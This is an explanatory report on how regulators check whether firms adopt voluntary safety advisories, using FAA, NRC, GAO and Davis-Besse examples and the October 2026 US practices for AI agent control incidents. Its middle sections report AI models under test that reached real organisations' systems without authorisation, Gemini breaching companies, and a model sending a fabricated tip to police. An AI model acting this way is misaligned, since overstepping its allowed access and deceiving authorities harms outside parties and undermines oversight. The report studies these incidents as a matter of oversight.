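# Checking whether AI developers adopt industry-wide safety advisories, and keep to them

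## What a safety advisory is and how its adoption can be checked

A safety advisory is guidance that a regulator or industry body sends to all or many firms in an industry, recommending action without legally requiring it. Airlines, nuclear plants, power companies, hospitals and software makers all receive such guidance, often after an accident or a near miss (an event that could have caused harm but did not). In October 2026 the US government sent AI developers recommended practices of the same kind. Firms may lawfully ignore an advisory, so someone has to check whether they adopted the practice, meaning that they actually use it, and whether they still use it years later. A lapse occurs when a firm stops using a practice it had adopted.

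### Advisories, requirements and pledges

In aviation, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues safety alerts to operators. Its page *Safety Alerts for Operators (SAFOs)*, last updated in May 2026, describes these alerts as an information tool for making recommendations to airlines, training centres and others. Under an internal FAA order, *Safety Alerts for Operators* (2006), operators take the recommended action voluntarily and are responsible for carrying it out. A requirement, by contrast, is a rule, order or licence condition whose breach the regulator can punish.

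In practice, there is no sharp line between advisories and binding requirements. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, uses a range of documents, from advisory to binding. The NRC's *Generic Communications Program* describes the less forceful ones, and the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Generic Communications Program* (2005) adds the binding one.

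| Document | Use | What the plant owes |
|---|---|---|
| Information notice | Passes on recent operating experience | No reply, though the NRC expects plants to consider whether it applies to them |
| Regulatory issue summary | Explains the NRC's position or invites voluntary participation | Any reply is voluntary |
| Generic letter | Asks for information, analysis or corrective action | Typically a reply |
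| Bulletin | Asks for information or action on an urgent matter | A reply |
| Order | Changes, suspends or revokes a licence, or directs other action | Compliance |

According to the NRC's *Generic Communication Products*, a regulation requires plants to answer a bulletin, but the bulletin cannot require them to do what it recommends. The regulator therefore gets a written answer from every plant, even where it cannot punish inaction.

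Firms do not always feel free to decline an advisory. In 1998 a US Senate committee complained of "generic communications that reactor operators feel obligated to follow", in a passage that staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later quoted. Auditors from the NRC's inspector general read 65 security advisories that the NRC had issued between September 2001 and January 2005, and judged that 14 percent appeared to contain requirements. NRC staff replied that they knew of no new requirements in the advisories.

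A recommendation to a single organisation is easier to follow up than an industry-wide advisory. The Congressional Research Service's *GAO and Inspector General Recommendations to Agencies* defines such a recommendation as a formal suggestion, made after careful study of an agency's activities, that is meant to resolve a problem identified there. Agencies may decline recommendations from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of the US Congress, but they cannot easily ignore them. Mixon's *Implementing GAO Recommendations and Audit Follow-up* explains that the agency's head must tell Congress in writing within 180 days what the agency has done, and that GAO staff ask again at least once a year and post the status in a public database. The issuer of an industry-wide advisory has no such record for each recipient, and each firm decides for itself whether the guidance applies.

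A company that makes a pledge chooses the wording. Several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, promised the US government they would report their systems' capabilities and limitations (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*). Many also publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Outsiders can hold a company to these commitments only as far as the wording is specific, and the company can usually rewrite them.

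### Why regulators choose advisories

The first attraction of a safety advisory is that a regulator can issue it quickly. The FAA's *Announcement of Safety Alert for Operators (SAFO) Web Site* (2006) listed as a merit of the new alerts that the agency could post them promptly, when their content might be most valuable. The NRC sent plants an information notice five days after workers discovered a corrosion cavity in the Davis-Besse reactor, and a bulletin six days after that. This was faster than usual; NRC managers generally expected it to take several months. By contrast, before the NRC can impose a binding change to existing plants' equipment or procedures, it must normally show that the change would add substantially to public protection and that the gain justifies the cost.

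Advisories also suit a regulator that is unsure what works. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue that in binding AI regulation, specific rules are easier to enforce than broad principles, but go out of date faster and encourage box-ticking. For now they favour mandatory principles under close oversight, because they assume that safety practices are still new and that regulators are better at judging a company's methods than at prescribing them. An advisory avoids part of this difficulty because it can be as detailed as a rule, and the issuer can replace it the next year without repealing anything.

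Advisories still leave the enforcement problem unsolved, which is partly why they take little effort to run. In its 2006 order, the FAA described it as significant that the alerts do not burden inspectors with responsibilities outside their existing work programmes. The agency did plan to add material from the alerts to its inspectors' data-collection tools "as required", so inspectors might come across the subject in their ordinary work, but nobody had the job of checking who had followed a given alert.

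### From issue to re-verification

For example, a regulator might advise a hundred AI developers to have a second engineer approve any change that widens a model's network access during testing.

When a regulator issues a safety advisory, this establishes what the guidance was and when firms could first have read it, but not whether anyone did. The FAA, for example, posted its alerts on a website, mailed no paper copies and told operators to check the site periodically.

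An acknowledgement shows that the advisory reached someone at the firm, perhaps a compliance officer who has never met the engineers who run the tests. A self-report is the firm's unchecked statement that it has acted. If a developer reports that second approval is now company policy, the regulator can later compare that claim with records, but it doesn't yet know whether engineers follow the policy when a test stalls. A sign-off is an entry in an official register marking the advisory as dealt with, as English hospitals do with patient safety alerts. It usually gives the regulator even less information than a self-report.

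Kolt and colleagues suggest that AI developers should report near misses as well as actual harms, and also the circumstances in which safety procedures failed or the company did not adopt them. A form for reporting on an advisory is more useful if developers can describe such circumstances than if it offers only a box for "complete".

Closeout is the issuer's decision that a response is sufficient and the matter is finished. It proves that the issuer was satisfied with the evidence it had. In a review of its recommendations to the Defense Department, GAO counted a recommendation as implemented if the action met its intent, even if the action didn't follow its exact wording. This is sensible, since an agency may find a better remedy than the auditors did, but it means "closed" can cover quite different practices. An older GAO guide for auditors also warns that "acceptance of a recommendation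 does not ensure results".

Verification is a check by someone outside the firm, using records, interviews, tests or direct observation. For the invented advisory, an inspector could look for the second approval on every change to network access in the past six months, or ask an engineer to attempt a change alone and watch whether the system blocks it. In a third-party audit, an organisation independent of the developer does this against stated criteria. The result is good evidence about the teams and dates the inspector sampled, but someone must re-verify to establish whether the firm still follows the advisory next year.

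The NRC tried to check whether plants still kept to its most important past advisories, but the attempt went badly. Its reactor office started with a list of 104 bulletins and generic letters and asked staff to rank them. Management approved a plan to sample six to ten of these, with inspections at eight to ten sites. Staff could not agree on which mattered most, and they ended up reviewing two documents at 12 plants. One of the two was a regulatory issue summary, a type of document that the original list had left out. The office nonetheless told the commissioners that its generic communications were effective. An NRC statistician told the inspector general's auditors that even the planned sample was too small to support that conclusion, and staff then said that they had only ever intended a case study. The review has some value as a case study, but it left the rest of the list unexamined.

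### Why practices lapse

Safety measures can lapse for the same reasons as other procedures in any large organisation. The engineer who insisted on second approval leaves, and her successor sees the step on a checklist without knowing why it was added. Managers combine two jobs into one after a budget cut. Someone rewrites the procedure for new software and drops a line whose purpose nobody remembers. A different incident happens, and managers ask about that instead.

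The inspector general's audit documents similar weaknesses on the regulator's side. The NRC programme tracked each document only until it was issued. Follow-up then fell to each plant's project manager, and the auditors warned that these managers might track it in different ways or not at all. They had at least four databases to choose from. Internal guidance specified what had to happen before closeout, but not where to record it. The agency's attention also shifted after the attacks of September 2001, when it set up a new security office. That office sent out advisories before it had written procedures for them and kept no comprehensive log of what it had sent. More recently, GAO reported in its 2026 letter to the NRC that the commission had difficulty hiring and keeping the people it needs to license advanced reactors.

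This evidence suggests that a regulator may be unable to notice when firms lose practices, though it doesn't measure how quickly that happens.

### How much the interval between checks matters

The numbers in this example are invented too. Suppose that all hundred developers use second approval on the day of a check and afterwards lose the practice at a constant rate d per year. After t years, the share that still uses it is e^(−dt). The next check comes after T years, finds every lapse and restores the practice everywhere, and the cycle starts again from 100 percent. The average of e^(−dt) between one check and the next is

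average adoption = (1 − e^(−dT)) / (dT)

With d = 0.2, about 18 of the hundred developers stop following the practice in the first year. Average adoption is then about 91 percent with yearly checks and about 63 percent with checks every five years.

| Lapse rate d | Average, yearly checks | Average, five-yearly checks | Adoption just before a five-yearly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98% | 88% | 78% |
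| 0.2 | 91% | 63% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 37% | 8% |

The formula depends only on the product of d and T, so a practice that lapses twice as fast must be checked twice as often to keep the same average.

The formula depends on strong assumptions. A real lapse rate may not be constant; it could jump when a key person leaves or a company reorganises. The formula also leaves out lapses that firms notice and repair themselves, which makes the averages too low, and lapses that inspectors miss, which makes them too high. Missed lapses matter more when checks are rare. If each check restores only half of the lapsed practices, the long-run averages for d = 0.2 fall to about 77 percent with yearly checks and 39 percent with five-yearly ones. Firms that know the inspection date in advance can also restore the practice the week before, and inspectors will then record full adoption whatever the average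 was.

The date of measurement matters as much as the interval between checks. With checks every five years and d = 0.2, accurate surveys of the same hundred firms would report 37 percent the day before a check and 100 percent the day after.

### What a rate of implementation counts

GAO's figures show the same difficulty in real data. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter of 25 June to the NRC's chairman, reported that agencies across the government had implemented 77 percent of the recommendations GAO made five years earlier. The NRC's rate was 100 percent. But in May 2026 the NRC had 26 open recommendations, 11 of which GAO ranked as priorities, and it had implemented no priority recommendation since GAO's previous letter in May 2025.

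These figures are compatible because they describe different sets of recommendations. The 100 percent refers to recommendations from one period, which the NRC had five years to carry out. The 26 are outside that group. The last figure covers about a year of work on the items GAO considers most valuable, nine in the 2025 letter and two added later. A reader who saw only the first or the last figure would get too favorable or too harsh a view of how the NRC responds to its auditors.

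The government-wide 77 percent also needs careful reading, because GAO changed the period it measures. Through fiscal year 2024, GAO counted the recommendations agencies had implemented after four years, and the 2024 result was 70 percent. For 2025 it switched to five years, explaining that agencies keep working on recommendations in the fifth year, which in past data had added four percentage points on average. About four of the seven points of apparent improvement may therefore come from the longer window. GAO still missed its target of 80 percent. Its web page, *Recommendations*, still gives about 75 percent over four years. Mixon's article gives about 77 percent as a ten-year average, which is a different measure from the 77 percent in the 2026 letter.

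All of these rates come from an auditor that contacts each agency every year about recommendations it wrote for that agency alone, and close to a quarter of the recommendations are still not carried out after five years. The rates also count every recommendation equally. One that is still open at the NRC is to add security features so that nobody can use a forged licence to buy enough radioactive material for a dirty bomb.

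## The US government's October 2026 practices for AI training and testing incidents

On 16 October 2026 three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and test highly capable AI agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies and public bodies defend their computer systems. NIST lists the document as *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. The practices apply to today's systems, because "super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's name for AI in general. A recent executive order tells federal agencies to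 use the term in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) handled the agency's part of the work. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI systems. None of the three agencies licenses AI developers the way the NRC licenses reactors. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reported that NIST calls the publication a "voluntary document".

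### Addressees and stages

The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little human supervision, according to the lawyers' summary in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Companies that only deploy such agents may use the practices too. CISA particularly emphasised unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. Developers often switch safeguards off during tests to measure what a model can do without them.

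This audience is a type of organisation, and neither account mentions a list of recipients, so anyone who wanted to report an adoption rate would first have to decide which companies to count. That should be easier than in aviation or healthcare, since only a handful of companies train the most capable models.

The ten practices fall into five stages. The table's last column lists records that a developer would create by following them and that an outside checker could ask to see.

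| Stage | Practices | General aim | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1–2 | Limit what agents can do and get staff ready for incidents | Risk assessments, drills, outside auditors' findings |
| Detect | 3–4 | Notice unexpected activity and make sure the monitoring works | Written limits for each agent, results of tests on the monitoring |
| Respond | 5–6 | Preserve evidence and stop the activity | Time-stamped logs, shutdown policies |
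| Recover | 7 | Confirm that controls work before agents resume | The decision to restart, the risk accepted, an after-action report |
| Report | 8–10 | Inform affected parties, government and the public | Dated notices and reports |

An inspector could begin with the risk assessments. Under the practices, a developer should assess the risk before it starts a training run, test or deployment, and should go ahead only if senior leadership is satisfied. One assessment may cover several runs. An inspector could easily check whether an assessment exists, when it was written and who approved it. Judging whether the leadership was right to be satisfied would be much harder, because the summaries mention no threshold for acceptable risk.

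Most of the agencies' recommendations for the last three stages apply only after something has gone wrong. A developer that has had no incident for two years could show an inspector its policies, logs and drills, but nobody would know how its staff would behave if stopping an agent meant losing a week of expensive training.

### What counts as a control incident

The agencies introduce a new term, "SI control incident", for an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The measures are those that set the limits of the task or ensure human oversight, and the policies may be explicit or implicit. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. If an agent obeys a malicious command that an outsider hid in a web page, the agencies treat the action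 as instructed, so the event is not primarily a control incident.

In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the problem, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident, a computer system or the information on it is the target. One event can be both, for example when an agent breaks into another company's system. A control incident need not involve hacking, and the agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised messages to outsiders.

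The agencies also depart from the usual meaning of a near miss. They define an "SI control near-miss" as an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one". An event can therefore qualify even if the loss of control it risked would not have hurt anyone.

These definitions leave a lot to the developer's judgement. Suppose an agent assigned to fix a bug in one folder also edits a file in another. One company might call this a significant breach of an implicit limit, another might call it a near miss, and a third might treat it as an ordinary software fault. If all three sent CAISSI their yearly totals, the differences would partly reflect how each company classifies events.

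*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a December 2026 opinion piece in TechRadar by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, calls the exclusion of attacker-directed actions a blind spot. A company whose systems an agent has damaged has little reason to care who instructed the agent. The exclusion makes more sense for someone who wants to know whether developers keep their own agents under control, since including attacks by outsiders would make the count harder to interpret.

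### Auditors and reports to government

The agencies recommend that developers work with independent external auditors and evaluators to assess how they control and monitor their agents and detect incidents. This is the part of the document closest to verification. But the developer chooses the auditor, and the published summaries don't specify what qualifications auditors need, what criteria they should use, how often they should carry out assessments or who should receive the findings. A company could commission one assessment, keep the result to itself and truthfully say it had followed the recommendation.

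Developers should first meet any legal duties they have, including any duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA. After that, the agencies invite them to share information on control incidents and near misses with CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. These voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without authorisation and why. One reason could be that the developer had never put a safeguard in place, which is the kind of detail Kolt and colleagues wanted developers to report.

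The summaries differ on when developers should share details with the public. The Vanguard USA describes a recommendation to share them "where appropriate, as early as feasible", while National Law Review describes sharing "when and where required". The first wording would have developers publish some things that no law requires, while the second would add little to existing law.

Even if developers reported every incident, the government couldn't tell from the reports who has adopted the practices. Each report shows only that a safeguard failed or was missing at one developer on one day. The number of reports is also a poor measure of adoption, because a developer that adopts the detection practices will probably notice more incidents than one that doesn't. If CAISSI received twelve reports from one company and none from another, the second company might have better control of its agents,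 weaker monitoring or a legal department that is more cautious about reporting.

### No provision for checking adoption

The published summaries mention no request for developers to acknowledge the document or report whether they have adopted its practices, no agency assigned to verify adoption, and no date for a review. National Law Review's summary covers each practice in all five stages, so a formal duty to reply would be a surprising omission, though a sentence about future revisions could more easily have been left out. The nearest equivalent among the NRC's documents is the information notice, although the NRC at least has inspectors who visit the plants.

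MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes NIST's plans from November to update its general guidance on incident response, set up a community where organisations exchange lessons, and convene Task Group 8. This group, part of a consortium that NIST runs, covers the capabilities, monitoring and containment of agents. Its members commented on the October practices before publication, and organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents are to discuss their difficulties in the group. CAISSI could use those meetings to ask which practices each developer uses, but the plans MeriTalk reports are for discussion and new guidance.

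The government also tests AI models. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) reported that the three companies had agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, apparently CAISSI under its earlier name, evaluate their models before release. The centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations. Such tests can show what a finished model is capable of, but not whether the developer assessed the risk before training began or whether anyone was watching the model during internal tests months earlier.

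Courts, customers and insurers might put pressure on developers where the agencies do not. National Law Review predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, even though the agencies expressly say that the document is not legal or compliance guidance. It also expects the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. That is plausible, and an insurer's questionnaire would in effect collect self-reports. But National Law Review also advises companies to consider running incident investigations under the direction of counsel, so they can keep the findings confidential. Fear of lawsuits could therefore make developers more likely to adopt the practices but less willing to show anyone the evidence.

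### The test incidents of mid-2026

In the months before the agencies published the practices, several developers disclosed that models under test had reached outside systems. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed a case that affected Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic followed on 30 July with three cases at three organisations. On 4 August, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's tests. Google and Meta had also made disclosures by October.

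The Mitiga co-founder counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that the four companies disclosed between July and October, and says about half reached an outside party. A personal tally in the same article, based on company reports and other documented cases, exceeds 80. The article doesn't explain how the author separated incidents, so the larger figure is a rough estimate.

The incidents were probably not the original reason for the guidance. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan had already recommended that NIST add AI to existing guidance on incident response. NIST held a workshop on the subject with more than 400 participants on 14 May 2026, about two months before OpenAI's disclosure. NIST presents the October practices as progress on the 2025 recommendation. The news outlet CyberScoop, quoted by The Vanguard USA, described them as following a summer in which models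 had escaped their testing environments. Both accounts can be true, because the project was already under way when the summer gave the agencies recent examples of the incidents they went on to define.

Anthropic's three cases probably meet the agencies' definition, because nobody told the models to enter real organisations' systems and the purpose of the exercise implicitly ruled it out. But Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reported that the models' instructions said they were in a simulated environment, and that they mistook real systems for part of it. One could therefore argue that they were following instructions when they attacked what they took to be their assigned targets. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed both a failure of operational security and the models' willingness to take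 harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

### Anthropic's call for retrospective reviews

Anthropic's 30 July post, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, appeared eleven weeks before the federal practices and included the sentence "We encourage other AI labs to perform similar reviews." That sentence works as an informal safety advisory, although it came from a competitor and no regulator backed it.

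Anthropic had described a practice that other developers could copy. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed the records of more than 141,000 past test runs of its models' hacking abilities and found the three incidents. Two of the three affected organisations didn't know that anyone had accessed their systems until Anthropic told them. If a developer never reviews its past test runs, both it and the affected organisation may stay unaware of such an incident.

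Small random samples would probably be of little use. If each of the three incidents took up a single run, an auditor who picked 1,000 of the 141,000 runs at random would have had about a 2 percent chance of including at least one of them. An outside checker would do better to test the developer's search method, for example by planting a few artificial incidents in the records and seeing whether the search finds them.

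Anthropic's sentence set no deadline and did not define a sufficient review. Evidence about what other developers did is thin.

| Developer | Disclosure | Review of past tests | Known prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July; three more incidents days later | Found further incidents; extent of search unclear | Not stated; the further incidents followed its own first disclosure |
| Anthropic | 30 July | Yes, by its own account | OpenAI's disclosure |
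| Google | About four months after an incident in May | No information | No information |
| Meta | Between July and October | No information | No information |
| Microsoft, xAI | No information | No information | No information |

Anthropic's advice almost certainly did not prompt OpenAI to find or disclose its additional incidents. The Straits Times' *Anthropic's models gained unauthorised 'real-world' access during testing*, a news agency report on Anthropic's post, already mentions that OpenAI had announced them days after its first disclosure.

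According to the TechRadar article, one of Google's Gemini models breached three companies in May, and Google took roughly four months to confirm it. That puts the confirmation around September, after Anthropic's call to search old records. Google may have found the breach through such a search, but the article doesn't specify, and Google may equally have acted on a complaint from one of the companies or a journalist's question. Meta's disclosures are even less informative, because the article gives no date or cause for them.

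The only developer that clearly carried out a large retrospective review did so before the advice existed, in response to a competitor's bad news. Nobody has established that any developer carried out a review because Anthropic recommended it, or that any developer declined to do one.

Anthropic's own review didn't permanently resolve the matter either. On 18 July, twelve days before the post, one of its models sent a fabricated tip to the police in Philadelphia. The company said this went undetected for 72 days, until late September. The July review covered tests of hacking abilities, and the tip may have come from another kind of run. If so, a developer could have followed Anthropic's advice fully and still missed a similar incident.

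Evidence is also lost when incidents are discovered late. The Mitiga co-founder says companies typically keep their logs for 90 days. OpenAI notified Australia of one breach after 84 days, when an organisation with that policy would have six days left to save its logs of the day of the breach. After four months, as in Google's case, those logs would be gone. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's May workshop noted that developers can't always recreate an incident instead, because an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions. Anthropic could review its past tests only because it had kept the transcripts.

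### Responses to the October practices by December 2026

Anthropic's November statement comes closest to a public response. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports on a post in which the company said it had "hardened our evaluation environments". Anthropic had temporarily stopped many of the tests in which its models can go online. Where a test of web search cannot do without a connection, the company now monitors it in real time. These steps overlap with the federal recommendations on preparation and detection. But Anthropic wrote that it took them "in response to our own incidents", and some of the work predates the federal document. By 30 July, the company had suspended tests that might reach the public internet, and it described further changes on 31 August.

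Whether this counts as a success for the agencies depends on whether one is measuring adoption or the influence of their advice. If an inspector had visited Anthropic in December and found the monitoring in use, the company would have adopted the practice, whatever its reasons. But the agencies couldn't have claimed credit, because a practice that began in August can't be a response to advice from October. Anyone surveying developers should therefore ask when each practice began as well as whether it is in place.

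All of these changes are self-reported. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, likewise said on a podcast in July that his company had paused its testing while it improved the security of its test environments. On 31 August Anthropic said it planned to work with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on an independent review of its incidents, which could verify parts of the company's account. But the planned review concerned the causes of particular incidents, and Anthropic announced it more than six weeks before the federal practices appeared.

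Evidence that a developer had not adopted a practice would be a refusal from the company or a check that found the practice missing. National Law Review, The Vanguard USA and TechRadar report neither. The TechRadar article names no developer that had adopted the practices by December, but its author was advising companies that might become victims and had little reason to list adopters. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI should therefore be recorded as "no information". A company that had said nothing after two months might have been following the practices since before October, still been changing its procedures, or decided to ignore the document. CAISSI could write to each company and ask which of the ten practices it uses, since when, and who outside the company has checked.

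## Corrosion warnings to US nuclear plants and the Davis-Besse reactor

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has for decades written to every plant it licenses to ask what the plant has done about a problem. Between 1980 and early 2002 it issued 17 documents about boric acid, a chemical in reactor cooling water that can eat through steel when the water leaks. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that the acid had eaten a cavity through the full 6.63 inches of steel in the top of their reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the cooling water.

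In the summer of 2002, an NRC task force investigated why nobody had prevented the damage at Davis-Besse. Its members read records from the plant and the agency, watched the plant's inspection videos and interviewed people from both. In the *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, published that September, they concluded that the event was preventable and blamed the agency as well as the plant.

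### Documents that needed no answer

The NRC calls its guidance to a whole class of plants a generic communication. Of the four kinds, only generic letters and bulletins normally need a response. The 17 documents on boric acid were 12 information notices, three bulletins and two generic letters. Three of the 17 came out after workers discovered the cavity, so plants had received 14 warnings beforehand, ten of them notices that needed no response. The table lists the most important of the 14, drawn mainly from the NRC's *Primary System Leakage and Boric Acid Corrosion Operating Experience*, an appendix to the task force's report.

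| Date | Document | Subject | Reply the NRC requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1980 | Information notice | Corroded pump bolts at Fort Calhoun | None |
| June 1982 | Bulletin | Corroded and cracked bolts at several plants | Reports on leaking joints and bolt inspections |
| December 1986 | Information notice | Corroded cooling pipe and nozzle at Arkansas Nuclear One | None |
| April 1987 | Supplement to the 1986 notice | Corrosion on top of the reactor at Turkey Point 4 | None |
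| November 1987 | Supplement to the 1986 notice | Corrosion pits in the top of the reactor at Salem 2 | None |
| March 1988 | Generic letter | Programmes to control boric acid corrosion | Assurance that the plant had one |
| April 1997 | Generic letter | Cracked nozzles in the top of the reactor | Plans for monitoring and inspection |
| August 2001 | Bulletin | Cracks running around the nozzles | Past findings and inspection plans |

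The two 1987 supplements came closest to describing what later happened in Ohio. Davis-Besse is a pressurised water reactor. Operators of this type of reactor dissolve boric acid in the cooling water because boron absorbs neutrons, which helps control the nuclear reaction. The lid of the reactor vessel, called the head, is carbon steel, and about 69 tubes, called nozzles, pass through it to carry the control rods. If cooling water escapes onto the head, it quickly turns to steam and leaves boric acid crystals behind. The crystals do little harm when dry, and engineers at the plant and at the NRC expected them to stay dry because the head of a running reactor is hotter than 500°F.

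At Turkey Point, workers had found more than 500 pounds of crystals on the head and severe corrosion of parts around it. At Salem, they found a rust-coloured pile three feet by five feet by one foot, and nine pits in the steel, up to 0.4 inches deep. The NRC warned in the first of these supplements that a small leak near hot surfaces can boil and concentrate, which makes the acid more corrosive. According to the task force, the agency's 1988 letter, which plants had to answer, left out the notice's details of how a reactor head could corrode. Most of the Davis-Besse staff the task force interviewed did not know about the two cases. The plant put little of the notice's content into its corrosion programme until May 2002, two months after the discovery.

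The NRC task force inferred from the continuing leaks that the agency's and the industry's actions had not been effective. The inference is convincing for Davis-Besse but weaker for the 73 pressurised water reactors in the task force's data as a whole, because plants were ageing throughout the period and nobody knows how many avoided damage because of a warning.

### The 1988 letter and the audit of ten plants

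In Generic Letter 88-05, the NRC asked plants for assurance that they had systematic measures to stop boric acid from weakening the cooling system. Davis-Besse wrote a procedure, which took effect in September 1989. The NRC then sent people to check, which many issuers of advisories never do. NRC staff and a contractor audited the programmes at ten plants, including Davis-Besse, and rated eight plants "satisfactory", two "good" and none "excellent". The agency published the results in 1990.

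Davis-Besse was among the eight. The auditors suggested that the plant formally train the people who inspected for boric acid and formally document the inspections. Nobody from the NRC went back to check whether the plant had done either, and in 2002 the plant could find no evidence that it had.

The auditors reviewed programme documents, talked to staff and toured the accessible areas. These steps can establish that a plant has a programme and that its staff can describe it. But the programme at Davis-Besse was new, and an audit in its first months could not show what engineers would do years later when they found a leak shortly before a planned restart.

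A return visit about the two suggestions might not have prevented the cavity either, because by 1999 an inspector could have marked both as done. In 1996 the plant added an inspection checklist to its procedure, but some engineers thought the form had little value and said that staff typically left it unfinished. The plant could not find some of the completed forms. In 1998 acid destroyed nuts on a valve at Davis-Besse, and the plant responded with an hour of training. The course and its test both covered the warning signs of corrosion, yet some who attended still did not understand that red or brown deposits meant that steel was dissolving.

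In August 1991 the NRC issued Inspection Procedure 62001 for a more thorough check. Inspectors were to verify that a plant had a boric acid programme, that its written guidance was adequate and that staff were carrying it out. They never used the procedure at Davis-Besse, even in the special inspection that followed the valve damage. The NRC cancelled it in 2001 because inspectors across the country had seldom used it. In August 1991 the NRC had also issued a companion procedure for checking whether plants learned from events elsewhere. Inspectors never used that one at Davis-Besse either, and the NRC cancelled it in 2001 for the same reason.

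How often inspectors used a procedure is poor evidence of whether plants needed it. Until April 2000, the NRC had a core set of inspections for every site and optional ones for areas where a regional office saw or suspected a problem. Regional and headquarters staff regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer, and the regional office was preoccupied with other plants in those years. If inspectors choose where to use a procedure, a plant with a good reputation may never get the check that would test that reputation.

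### Cracked nozzles and unverified assumptions

In 1991 a French reactor, Bugey 3, developed a crack through one of its nozzles. In the US, owners' groups, which are associations of utilities whose reactors came from the same manufacturer, studied the risk to their own plants. They concluded that if leaking nozzles corroded a head, staff would notice deposits on their routine inspection tours long before the damage became dangerous. The NRC agreed in November 1993 but recommended that plants consider better leak detection. No US plant installed a system designed for such leaks.

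This conclusion depended on what plants did during refuelling. The group that included Davis-Besse assumed that its members would repair leaking joints above the head at each outage and clean off the deposits, so that a fresh leak from a nozzle would be visible. Neither the group nor the NRC checked that they did. At Davis-Besse, engineers ranked the leaking joints by severity and left some for the next outage, although the plant had promised in response to the 1988 letter to repair them all. They had to inspect the head by pushing a camera through small drainage holes, and in 1996 one engineer estimated that they could see only 50 to 60 percent of it. Larger openings had been proposed in 1990, but the plant dropped the proposal in 1992, revived it in 1994 and then deferred it at least 11 times.

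A safety case had thus come to depend on a voluntary practice. In 1994 a plant engineer noticed this weakness and filed a report questioning the plant's decision to close its record of the commitment. The plant closed the engineer's report two months later, reasoning that its existing inspections were acceptable and that the enhanced inspection was an NRC recommendation, not a requirement. The plant was right about the inspection's legal status, and this is the clearest case in the record of a plant declining part of an advisory because compliance was voluntary.

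In response to the same crack, French regulators required plants from the early 1990s to remove the insulation and inspect the head at every outage. Plants also had to test nozzles with electrical currents, which can reveal a crack before it leaks. Repeated testing became so expensive that French operators decided to replace many of the heads. Comparing the two countries doesn't show how much difference the legal requirements made by themselves, because the regulators also disagreed on the engineering. The French wanted to prevent leaks through the nozzles, while the NRC was content to detect them. Still, French regulators had much the same evidence and considered the more expensive measures justified a decade before the discovery in Ohio.

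The NRC returned to the subject in Generic Letter 97-01, asking plants how they planned to monitor nozzles for cracks and whether they intended to go beyond visual inspection. The owners' groups answered in July 1997 on behalf of their members. The NRC accepted the owners' group programme covering Davis-Besse and closed the matter in November 1999 with a letter that closely followed a standard form.

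The NRC had also asked plants whether resin beads from their water filters had ever entered the cooling system, since this can cause another kind of cracking. In April 1998 a filter at Davis-Besse had failed and released resin during a shutdown. The form letter closing the matter did not mention the resin question. It also left out the usual warning that the NRC might inspect later, and the agency never inspected what the plant had done about the 1997 letter. The NRC thus closed the matter based on an association's answer about a programme that the association did not check.

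### What people at the plant could see

From 1998 there were clear signs of a leak. Boric acid coated the air coolers inside the reactor building, and workers cleaned them 17 times between November 1998 and May 1999, and another 11 times after repairing what they thought was the main leak. Filters on the radiation monitors had normally lasted a month, but at the worst times staff replaced them daily. In 1999 a laboratory found iron oxide on the filters and concluded that it had probably come from "a very small steam leak". The plant brought in large air filters to catch the particles.

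NRC staff knew much of this. Five consecutive inspection reports in 1999 covered the leakage, and a branch chief at the regional office recorded the symptoms in his logbook for about three years. Yet the agency made no focused attempt to find the source. Its staff saw leak rates below the legal limit and heard plausible explanations from the plant. In November 1999 the NRC relaxed the plant's requirements for the radiation monitors. The official handling the request did not know that the filters kept clogging.

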